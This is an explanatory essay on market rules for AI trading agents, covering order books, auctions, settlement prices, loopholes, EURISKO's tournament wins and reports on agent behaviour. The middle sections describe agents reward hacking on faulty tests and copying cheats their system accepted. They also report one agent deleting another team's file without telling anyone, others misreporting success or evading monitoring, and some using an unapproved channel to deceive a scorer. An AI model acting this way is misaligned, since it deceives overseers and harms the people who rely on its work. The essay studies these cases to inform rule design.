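# Designing market rules for AI trading agents: loopholes, edge cases and unintended strategies

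## Markets, trading agents and loopholes

Market design means writing the rules that determine what buyers and sellers may trade, who may take part, how a trade comes about and at what price. Economists have applied it to stock exchanges, electricity markets and auctions of radio spectrum. Some participants in these markets are now trading agents, programs that decide by themselves what to buy, sell or bid within limits set by an operator (the person or firm that deploys the program and answers for it). These agents can find ways to profit that the rules allow but nobody intended. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, compare a market to chess because the market's rules fix the possible moves and their outcomes. They conclude that participants' aims alone cannot explain their behaviour, so they treat the market's rules as part of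 aligning the agents.

### How orders become trades

The exchange, auction, platform or contest that runs a market and applies its rules is the venue. Most venues for shares and futures keep an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that have not yet found a match. Suppose that a small exchange for crates of apples has five orders in its book at 09:05:

| Order | Side | Crates | Price per crate | Arrived |
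|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sell | 10 | £22 | 09:00 |
| B | sell | 5 | £21 | 09:04 |
| C | sell | 5 | £21 | 09:01 |
| D | buy | 8 | £19 | 09:02 |
| E | buy | 10 | £18 | 09:03 |

A new order now comes in to buy 12 crates at no more than £21 each. The venue needs a matching rule, which decides which orders trade with each other, in what sequence and at what price. The usual rule is price-time priority, under which the best price goes first and, among equal prices, the earliest order goes first. So the buyer gets C's five crates and then B's five, all at £21. A wants £22, which is above the buyer's limit, so the order for the remaining two crates stays in the book as a bid at £21. The gap between the best bid and the best offer has narrowed from £2 to £1. Every bid in the book is still lower than every offer. This must be true after every possible sequence of orders, because otherwise the venue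 has failed to make a trade that both sides wanted. Computer scientists call such a condition an invariant.

An auction collects orders first and matches them all at one moment. If the apple exchange had collected the same six orders and chosen the single price at which the most crates change hands, it would again have sold ten crates at £21. The results differ if a second program also bids £21 for 12 crates, a millisecond after the first. In the order book, the earlier bid takes all ten crates, so a fast connection is worth money. It is worth almost nothing in the auction, because the two bids count as simultaneous and the venue divides the crates between them by lot or in proportion.

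In a sealed-bid auction of a single object, the payment rule changes how a sensible bidder behaves. Suppose three bids come in, of £50, £42 and £30. The highest bidder wins under both a first-price and a second-price rule, but pays £50 under the first and £42 under the second. Under the first-price rule, a sensible bidder therefore bids somewhat less than the object is worth to them. Bidding below that value under the second-price rule gains nothing and may lose them the object.

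Many markets trade promises about a later price instead of goods. On Monday a buyer and a seller agree on a contract for 100 crates at £20, to settle on Friday. No apples move. On Friday the venue announces a settlement price, the figure that determines what the contract finally pays, and the seller owes the buyer

$$q\,(S - p)$$

where *q* is the number of crates, *S* the settlement price and *p* the price agreed on Monday. At a settlement price of £23 the buyer receives £300; at £18 the sum is negative and the buyer pays £200. An event contract is simpler still, since it pays a fixed amount, say £1, if something happens and nothing if it does not. Somebody who bought it at 60p gains 40p or loses 60p. Everything then hangs on one number or one verdict, and the contract has to state where that comes from.

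### Where an agent's strategy comes from

The useful way for a designer to sort trading agents is by where their strategy comes from. A programmer writes a scripted algorithm's strategy. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes classical algorithmic trading as executing predetermined strategies by fixed rules. If such a program does something odd, somebody can usually find the line of code responsible.

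A learning agent finds its strategy by trial and error from the profits it receives, a method that computer scientists call reinforcement learning. Aldridge and colleagues give the standard formulation, in which the agent looks for the policy π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R_t\right]$$

A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does. *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ, usually a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In trading, the reward is often the return divided by the market's volatility, *R*ₜ = *r*ₜ/σₜ, so a gain of 1% counts as 2 when volatility is 0.5% and as 0.5 when volatility is 2%. The operator chooses the reward and the market's payoff rule determines the profit or loss it is based on, but the agent learns the policy without anyone writing it.

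Language-model agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their strategy comes from the text the model was trained on, the operator's instructions, and whatever the agent reads while it works, which may include the venue's rulebook. Aldridge and colleagues describe one such design, FINMEM. It has a module that sets the agent's risk tolerance and trading style, a layered memory for daily news, quarterly reports and annual reports, and a module that uses both to make decisions. Unlike the other kinds of agent, a language-model agent can also write messages to other participants.

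The kinds of trading agent overlap in practice. Developers train language models further by reinforcement learning, and a language model can write a script that then trades without any model running. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, cites AlphaGPT, a system at the hedge fund Man Group that generates trading ideas, codes them and tests them on past data. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, instead sorts financial AI by how much of the work it takes over, from single rules through predictions to whole workflows. This classification describes the technology's history reasonably well, but it is less useful to people writing market rules, who need to know whether anyone chose the behaviour a rule is meant to stop.

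### A small market with four kinds of trouble

Suppose the apple exchange lists its Friday contract under two rules. First, the settlement price is the price of the last crate traded on Friday before noon. Second, the exchange pays 1p for every minute an order stays in the book, because the designer wants plenty of offers for others to trade against.

One program posts a hundred offers to sell a crate at £900. Nobody will accept them, but they are orders in the book, so they earn £480 over an eight-hour day. This is a loophole, meaning a gap between the wording of a rule and its author's purpose that lets a participant profit. A scripted algorithm would exploit it only if a programmer had spotted it. A learning agent could discover it by trying prices at random and tracking the payments, and a language-model agent could find it by reading the rule.

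An edge case is a rare situation for which the rules give no answer or an absurd one. For example, suppose a storm closes the road on Friday and nobody trades a crate all morning. Without a last trade there is no settlement price, so holders of the contract cannot tell what they are owed.

Another program has been monitoring a public traffic camera on the road from the orchards, and buys contracts whenever the lorries run late. The designer had expected the traders to be growers with opinions about the harvest, and had not considered cameras. Trading on the camera is therefore an unintended strategy, a profitable way to trade that the designer did not foresee. It does no obvious harm here and may do some good, since the price reflects the delay sooner.

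Now suppose the road stays open and crates trade at £20. At 11:59 a program that holds contracts on 1,000 crates buys one crate for £30. Overpaying by £10 raises the settlement price by £10, which earns the program £10,000 on its contracts. This is manipulation, which means trading to create a false price, or a false impression of supply and demand, and to profit from it.

The categories overlap, and arguments about real cases are often about that overlap. The £900 offers were both an unintended strategy and a loophole. The purchase at 11:59 was manipulation, but it worked only because the rule made so much money depend on one trade, and a trader's lawyer would blame the rule. An edge case becomes a loophole once somebody can bring it about. For example, a trader who would gain from a missing settlement price could buy up every crate on Thursday night.

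### Who writes the rules

The same orders can be clever, forbidden or criminal, depending on whose rules cover them. Suppose a program posts a large bid for apples, waits for other buyers to raise theirs, sells to them and cancels its own bid before anybody can accept it. In a play-money contest whose organiser has banned only hacking, this is good play. On a venue that requires every order to be a genuine offer to trade, it breaks the rules, and the venue can fine or expel the operator. On an American futures exchange, it may be a crime. Traders call the practice spoofing, and Congress outlawed it on those exchanges in 2010, defining it by the intent to cancel.

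The venue writes the matching rule, the terms of its contracts and a rulebook of conduct that participants accept when they join. Legislators and regulators write the law, which the venue cannot waive. Regulators also publish expectations that do not have the force of law. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial services, addresses *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in British finance. The organiser of a contest has the most freedom and writes nearly all the rules, including the definition of winning.

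Brokers and banks, through which most private customers reach a market, add their own rules, and in 2026 these differ on whether a customer's AI agent may log in and trade. The American broker Robinhood (2026) has let customers connect their own AI agents to trade for them since May. The Chinese newswire 财联社 (2026) reports in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* that Charles Schwab, a competitor, blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in for a customer, and that Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or transact directly on its digital platform. Schwab plans a controlled channel through which outside models could look up balances and research but not move money.

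Whoever holds the pen needs a market-level objective first, meaning what the market as a whole is for, such as accurate prices or low trading costs. The decisions then follow in roughly this order:

1. What to pay for, through scores, prizes and settlement prices.
2. Who may enter, and with how many accounts.
3. How to match orders.
4. How to prevent collusion, in which sellers or traders together keep profits above the competitive level, when the agents reach it by habit and exchange no messages.
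5. What agents may say and promise to one another.
6. Which conduct to forbid, given that perhaps no person intended it.
7. What happens in edge cases such as defaults, errors, impossible prices and halts.
8. How to test the rules before the market opens.
9. How to watch the live market and change the rules.

The order is not strict. Designers often can't decide on settlement prices until they know who can enter the market, and they return to the first step after testing.

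### Where AI agents trade in late 2026

Scripted algorithms have traded on the big exchanges for decades, and machine learning is not new there either. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes Liz Martin, the head of Coinbase Institutional, as saying that algorithmic traders have used machine learning "forever". Language-model agents are newer, and the clearest evidence that they trade comes from private customers. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents at Robinhood, about 0.5% of the roughly 29 million users that Ang reports. Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account, but the tools supply market data as well as trades, so the number of orders must be smaller. The company has also announced an agent built into its app, which was still "coming soon" at the end of September. It can use only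 the money in a separate account, and the customer approves each trade unless they turn that setting off.

The crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have also introduced agentic trading. According to Ang's account from the research lab Transluce, AI agents repeatedly tried and failed to submit trades without an invitation on the crypto exchange Quidax on 19 and 20 September.

Large institutions are far more cautious. The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA and summarised in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents of some kind. Agents could act within predefined rules at 46%, needed human approval for certain actions at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. Including plans for the coming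 year, at most 9% expected to let agents execute trades or do similarly sensitive work, such as initiating payments. The sample is small and the firms reported on themselves, but other accounts are consistent with the results. Drawing on the Financial Times, the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production.

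The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. The British survey's figure for autonomy was much lower, but different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Counting agents that act within preset limits as autonomous raises the figure, and the British survey counted them separately.

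American banks are also moving in a less uniform direction than the British numbers suggest. In July, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) described agents taking up roles in trading, treasury and wealth management. By November, banking and industry sources were telling Reuters that banks had begun to tighten controls on their agents to prevent them from going rogue (*Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, 2026).

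Professional traders think autonomous trading is a long way off. They told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. Their managers are less sure. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, from the trade publication Risk.net, senior people at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm say hedging, the management of risk positions and bond markets are ready for automation, and one decision-maker wonders whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto analytics firm Nansen, told Ang that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. All of these people have a stake in the outcome. Gong, an academic at University College London, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term,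 with agents working as supervised assistants and as execution modules under tight constraints. Large firms already use agents in roughly this way, and private customers can already give them more autonomy.

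## Do AI agents call for more foresight than human traders?

A common claim about AI in markets is that designers must think further ahead for agents than for human traders. Tshilidzi Marwala gives the usual reasons in UNU's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, an opinion article that the United Nations University published in August 2026. Agents never stop working, learn quickly and "explore every incentive within a system", he writes, so they often find behaviour that nobody foresaw. He offers no data, and the usual argument runs together six premises that could be true or false separately:

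- Agents try far more strategies than people do.
- They follow the text of a rule, where people also follow custom.
- An operator can copy one agent's discovery to every other instance at once.
- Agents act faster than officials can.
- Fines and shame fall on the operator, not on the agent.
- People find agents' reasoning hard to predict.

If agents search widely, ignore custom and reason unpredictably, they are more likely to find something the designer missed. Copying, speed and weak deterrence make it more harmful to wait for trouble before repairing the rule. Waiting is reasonable when a person exploits a gap slowly and alone.

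### EURISKO in the Traveller tournaments

An early test of the claim comes from Trillion Credit Squadron, a war-game tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of warships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits and fought the other fleets. Players worked from hundreds of pages of rules (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). A fleet could have up to 100 ships, and players had to decide on about fifty factors for each ship, such as armour, fuel and engines.

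Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford University, gave his program EURISKO descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, each with a number for its worth. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them, analysed the results and adjusted the designs and the numbers. The number for energy guns, for example, fell from 500 to 100 because EURISKO found that ships could easily carry enough armour to withstand them. The program also turned its results into rules of thumb, or heuristics, that guided the next designs. The whole process took weeks and some 10,000 simulated battles.

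Most contestants in 1981 brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a listing posted by collins355, includes 75 missile ships built into planetoids. The fleet lost more ships than it sank in any exchange of fire, but it had enough ships to absorb the losses. In the first battle, the opponent sank 50 of EURISKO's ships in four rounds but lost 19 of its own 20, leaving it with one ship against 46. Most opponents surrendered within minutes, and one resigned without firing.

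EURISKO also had a tiny unarmed ship that was too agile for any reasonable enemy to hit. The program found the value of such a ship in a simulated battle, when a lifeboat survived for many rounds after the rest of its fleet was gone. EURISKO then designed another ship solely to destroy lifeboats, in case an opponent had the same idea.

The fleet broke no rules. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft by one of the people who ran tournament play, lists what had gone wrong in the first year. Missiles weighed nothing and their launchers could reload without limit. Some ships were statistically impossible to hit, and one game had run to 550 rounds without a result. But people were also exploiting the rulebook, if less thoroughly. Housman complains that players in general bought single batteries of weapons just to exploit a rule about damage, and that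 many tried to use robot pilots to get round a limit on pilots.

The organisers changed the rules significantly for 1982 and, Lenat told Johnson, announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. A year earlier, that would have left the program too little time, but by 1982 its heuristics were general enough to carry over to the new rules, and it won again. Lenat may have had more warning than he described, since a copy of Housman's draft, dated 4 February 1982, survives in a computer directory labelled with Lenat's initials. It is unclear which of the draft's proposals the organisers adopted. The 1982 fleet is also poorly documented. Pete, a hobbyist who tried to reconstruct both tournaments some 35 years later, had the 1981 listing but was still asking for the 1982 one.

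The organisers then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away. Repairing the rules had failed, but pressure on the operator worked at once because he was one identifiable professor who did not want to ruin other people's hobby.

Lenat credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. He left the program running overnight, and in the mornings he encouraged the most promising conjectures and weeded out mistakes. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, but neither of them could have won alone. Lenat had never played the game before the tournament, and neither he nor the program knew what a fleet was supposed to look like. The other contestants did, and they laughed at the fleet before they lost to it, according to a passage from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* quoted in *Professor Lenat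 and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*.

### How widely agents search

EURISKO supports the premise about search, since no person could fight 10,000 practice battles in a few weeks. It does not support Marwala's claim about "every incentive", because it did not try every possible fleet. Lenat relied on heuristics because an exhaustive program would have spent most of its time on nonsense.

It is also fairer to compare AI agents with all the human traders in a market than with one. Thousands of people with money at stake search the rules for loopholes at the same time, and they have found costly ones in spectrum auctions and power markets. Agents' wider search therefore matters most on a new or small venue, whose rules few people have studied. That search also depends on inexpensive practice. Because every experiment in a live market risks money, a learning agent mostly trains in a simulator and finds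 only the loopholes that the simulator reproduces.

Wide search can find gaps that a rule's own author missed. During one run, Lenat noticed that the worth of a new heuristic kept rising although it did nothing useful. The heuristic was finding the most valuable concepts in the program and listing itself as their creator, which Lenat had not foreseen even though he wrote the scoring system.

### Text, custom and permission

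Most learning agents never read the text of a rule, so the premise that agents follow it fits them badly. They respond to what the venue's software accepts and what that earns. If the rulebook forbids an order but the software accepts it and nobody penalises it, the prohibition does not affect their behaviour.

Language-model agents can read the rule, but they have also learned about custom from a great deal of human writing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what they do when rule and custom conflict. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, about four-fifths of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed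 it. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass in either of the forbidden ways.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. After reading a single sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had not read it. Vaid then gave agents a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

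These agents were given the text of the rule and broke it. Vaid thinks they took the accepted label as permission, much as people litter more where others have littered, but adds that agents could also learn a working method from the file. On either explanation, the agents followed the group's custom over the written rule, which is the reverse of the premise. The worry for a venue is that language-model agents may treat any order its software accepts as permitted. This is an extrapolation, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

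Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the rates. In its example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

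| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
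| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports these rates for the best and worst models, and names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as developers of the open-weight models. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios and has wide uncertainty, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is still too large to be explained by chance.

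A venue that does not control which models its participants use has to plan for the ones that cheat most. Even the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, matters at scale. If each of the 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood had one opportunity to cheat a day like those in the test, that rate would mean 1,200 cases of cheating a day. Ordinary trading probably offers fewer such opportunities than a test built to provide them.

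### One discovery, many copies

An operator can copy a learning agent's policy to a thousand accounts in seconds, which no firm can do with a trader's experience. These copies stay within the firm, because a firm that has found a profitable loophole has good reason to keep it secret. But many operators rent the same language model, so their agents may read a rulebook the same way and find the same loophole at about the same time, even if they have never been in contact.

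Vaid's largest experiment measured how cheating spreads from agent to agent. It used 12 networks of 256 agents, with one cheater planted in each network. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the loophole.

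The habit of cheating also weakens when an agent receives only notes from earlier work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in 70% of cases if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file.

Agents sometimes create their own communication channels. Faisal reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test but exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

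Warnings also spread, but they were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of Vaid's agents still cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. This difference is the study's best evidence for foresight.

### Speed and penalties

Speed is a good reason for automatic safeguards, but a weak reason to treat the newest AI agents as a special case. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the main American share indices fell more than 5% within minutes. An opinion article on the investment site Advisor Perspectives cites the crash as an accident that automated trading generated or amplified. The fast agents of 2010 followed rules that people had written, and exchanges responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Language-model agents are much slower,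 since a model may need several seconds to produce an answer. They can still act faster than officials, but so can human traders, because investigating a problem and rewriting a rule takes weeks or months.

Penalties are more interesting. Suppose a loophole earns a gain *g*, and the venue catches the trader with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*. A person who cares only about money stays honest if *pF* is greater than *g*, and shame or the fear of prison adds to the deterrent. A learning agent feels nothing except its reward, discounted by γ at each step. If the fine arrives *k* steps after the gain, it deters the agent only when

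$$\gamma^{k}\,p\,F > g$$

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of γ = 0.99, takes one step per minute and is certain to be fined £10,000. If the fine arrives at once, it outweighs any gain below £10,000. If it arrives after an eight-hour day, or 480 steps, it outweighs only gains below about £80. Real fines come years later, after training has ended, so they have no effect on the agent.

The operator still bears any penalty, and can retrain the agent or switch it off. The threat that ended EURISKO's tournament entries worked by influencing its operator. Marwala worries that responsibility spreads across opaque technical systems until nobody is clearly accountable, which he calls "automated deniability". This is a real danger when the operator is hard to identify or can plausibly say that nobody chose the behaviour.

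Language-model agents respond somewhat to the punishment of others. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had overturned an accepted cheat and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A trading firm would soon lose its licence if its staff responded this weakly to a colleague's punishment.

### Asymmetric understanding

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton University, gives the most careful defense of the premise about unpredictable reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) starts from asymmetric information, in which one side knows a fact that the other does not. A buyer may not know that the seller's apples are bruised, but still knows what a bruise is. Under what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other's best model of the first side is systematically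 wrong.

His definition of understanding is relative to a question. Somebody with a model *M* of the world understands the question if no correct, more detailed model *M′* would change the answer *a* by more than a tolerance ε, whatever intervention *i* the question allows:

$$\lVert a(M,i) - a(M',i) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the designer of the apple exchange wants to forecast how many offers a program will post if the payment for posting falls from 1p to 0.5p a minute. For this purpose, the designer understands the program if examining its inner workings would not change the forecast much. Doctors understood aspirin in this sense for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works, because a drug does not adapt to the person prescribing it the way a trading agent may adapt to a rule.

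Brunnermeier's main illustration is a move that AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Brunnermeier says the asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out the logic of the move, so it can be temporary. Opacity alone does not create the asymmetry, because an erratic program is hard to predict but does not understand anyone else.

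His case for simpler rules draws on robust mechanism design, the study of rules for a designer who knows little about the participants. Simple rules tend to be harder to game because they depend less on the details of the situation. He cites the economist Gabriel Carroll, who modeled an employer who does not know what actions a worker could take and wants protection against the worst case. Under the model's assumptions, the employer does best by paying the worker a fixed share of output.

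Suppose, for example, that the worker's share is half, and one known way of working produces £100 and costs the worker £10. The worker keeps £50 − £10 = £40. The worker would choose a method the employer has not thought of only if it left the worker at least £40. Such a method must produce at least £80, so the employer is guaranteed at least £40 without having to foresee which method the worker will use.

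The guarantee fails if the worker can fake the output. The apple exchange's 1p a minute was about as simple as a rule can be, but it still left a loophole because orders in the book were a poor measure of useful trading. Simplicity also helps by reducing the number of combinations in which rules can interact. Traveller's hundreds of pages gave EURISKO a great many such combinations. But blunt rules can block harmless trading too. A ban on outside data would be easy to state, but it would also stop the harmless trader with the traffic camera.

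Brunnermeier recommends simpler rules for central banks in particular. For markets, he wants separate segments that preserve a human fallback. He presents all this as speculative preparation for a bad scenario and thinks AI's advantages probably outweigh the risks.

### What designers can do with agents but not with people

The opinion article on Advisor Perspectives points out that agents, unlike people, can take part in limitless market simulations. The Bank for International Settlements has begun a project of this kind with European central banks. A venue that obtains a copy of an agent can run it through years of simulated trading before the agent places a real order. The designer then needs less foresight, because they can watch for loopholes instead of imagining them. The main weakness, as Brunnermeier notes, is that some models in controlled experiments behaved differently when there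 were signs that they were being monitored.

Agents also leave better records than people do. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent told its user that it had converted a set of tests, but its recorded reasoning mentioned that it had removed a failing one. Investigators of human traders rarely get such good evidence. However, written reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused an action, so an agent may have misbehaved even if its log shows no sign of it.

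Telling agents not to cheat works up to a point. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under it, and cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. Rule-makers who close one gap can expect the same kind of shift. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. However, some models have refused to collude when they had the chance.

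According to the Advisor Perspectives article, some research also suggests that AI agents may act more rationally than people, which could make markets more efficient and bubbles less likely. The article doesn't cite a specific study. If the finding is right, it also makes carelessly written rules riskier, because rational traders tend to use loopholes.

### Which premises hold for which agents

| Premise | Scripted algorithm | Learning agent | Language-model agent |
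|---|---|---|---|
| Tries far more strategies | Only if its programmer searches by machine | Yes, where practice is cheap | Partly: it can read the rules and write programs that search |
| Follows text, not custom | Follows its code | Follows neither, only reward | No: it may copy what it sees accepted |
| Copies discoveries at once | Within one firm | Within one firm | Also between agents that share records, and perhaps between firms that rent the same model |
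| Acts faster than officials | Yes | Yes | Yes, but much more slowly than a script |
| Escapes fines and shame | Yes, but its programmer does not | Yes, unless the penalty reaches its reward quickly | Partly: warnings and visible penalties reduce cheating |
| Is hard to predict | Usually not | Yes | Yes, although its logs help |

The case for more foresight is strongest for learning agents. They search widely for strategies, aren't guided by market custom, and don't change their behavior in response to a fine that arrives after training, so the designer has to get the payoffs right before they start. Scripted algorithms call for little more foresight than their programmers do, except that the market needs automatic protection against the algorithms' speed.

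The argument has to change for language-model agents, because they are not literal-minded and a clear instruction changes what most of them do. The danger is that many of them will infer what is allowed from what the venue accepts, all at the same time. Designers therefore need to pay most attention to the first days of a market, before the venue's software has accepted a bad order.

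## Choosing what to pay for: scores, prizes and settlement prices

A learning agent can discover a market's purpose only through the money it makes there, so if the market pays for the wrong thing, the agent learns to do the wrong thing. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this observation to argue for redesigning markets. Researchers usually treat the market as fixed, train an agent in it and credit the agent with the whole return, although the return also depends on the market. In a continuous order book, for instance, the prices of related assets diverge for a few milliseconds at a time. The first trader to act collects the difference, so agents trained in such a market learn to be fast, which may not benefit anyone else.

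### A problem with two levels

Chen and colleagues write the designer's task as

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta_C} J(\theta, \pi^*(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_h(\theta, \pi^*(\theta)) \ge \underline{U}_h \ \text{ for every person } h$$

θ stands for the designer's choices, such as what to pay for evidence and how to settle contracts. Θ with the subscript *C* is the set of choices that respect fixed commitments, such as contract terms and the right to dispute an outcome. *J* measures the market-level objective. The important symbol, π*(θ), stands for how everyone behaves once they have finished adapting to the rules θ. The condition on the right requires that no person end up below a reference level, for example what they get from the existing market. Without it, a designer could make prices more accurate by letting fast agents take money from slow people.

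The problem has two levels because the participants solve their own problems within the designer's. The apple exchange paid 1p for every minute an order stayed in the book. Let *J* be the narrowness of the gap between the best bid and the best offer. On the first morning, most growers behave as usual, a few post extra offers for the money, and the gap narrows. A designer who measures only that morning will keep the rule. Once the agents have learned, π*(θ) includes a hundred offers at £900, the gap is back to its original width, and the exchange is spending £480 a day on those offers. The exchange might then pay only for offers within £1 of the best price. But it still pays per order, so an agent can split one offer of 100 crates into 100 offers of one crate, and the designer has to work out the agents' response again.

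Nobody can calculate π*(θ) for a real market, and the same learners may settle into different strategies from different starting points, so designers usually rely on simulation. Chen and colleagues warn that agents can also game a badly chosen objective, so designers need to choose *J* as carefully as the payments. For example, if an exchange's objective is trading volume, two programs can make it look successful by selling the same crate back and forth.

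### Paying a monitor per report

Chen and colleagues tested several payment rules in a simulated prediction market. Each simulated world has up to 60 event contracts of the form "will dataset X be released by day 12?", which trade for 12 days. A sponsor with a budget of 400 pays for a monitor who looks for evidence, a market maker that always quotes a price, and a reviewer who settles the contracts. Independent sources of evidence turn up at random, three per contract on average. Each source the monitor finds has an average of two repeats from other outlets, which add no information.

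Thirty people take part. Ten have strong agents that discount the repeats, ten have weak agents that count repeats as fresh evidence, and ten trade slowly for themselves on private information alone. The probability that the reviewer settles contract *i* wrongly is

$$a_i \, e^{-\left(r_{\text{eff}}/\rho \,+\, \gamma E_i\right)}$$

where *a* is how ambiguous the contract is, *E* the independent evidence found, and *r* the reviewing effort left after the reviewer has dealt with the repeats. The constants ρ and γ set how much effort and evidence matter. If *a* is 0.2, the effort term is 2 and the evidence term is 1, the reviewer errs about 1% of the time. Should repeats use up half the effort, the error rate rises to 2.7%.

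The sponsor pays the monitor either for each report, which makes posting repeats profitable, or only for new independent evidence. Paying per report raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per world, and the number rose in 34 of the 40 worlds that Chen and colleagues had kept aside for testing. They rightly describe this result as "largely by construction", because they assumed that the monitor would post repeats for money and that repeats would use up the reviewer's effort.

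The market-level objective, *J*, changed little, which they had not built into the simulation. *J* is the improvement in price accuracy minus 0.5 for every wrongly settled contract. Paying for new evidence raised it only from 2.62 to 2.71. The drop in wrong settlements should have added about 0.7 by itself, so the accuracy part must have fallen by about 0.6. A sponsor who watched only *J* could easily have dismissed the difference between the two rules, even though it would have mattered to the people holding wrongly settled contracts.

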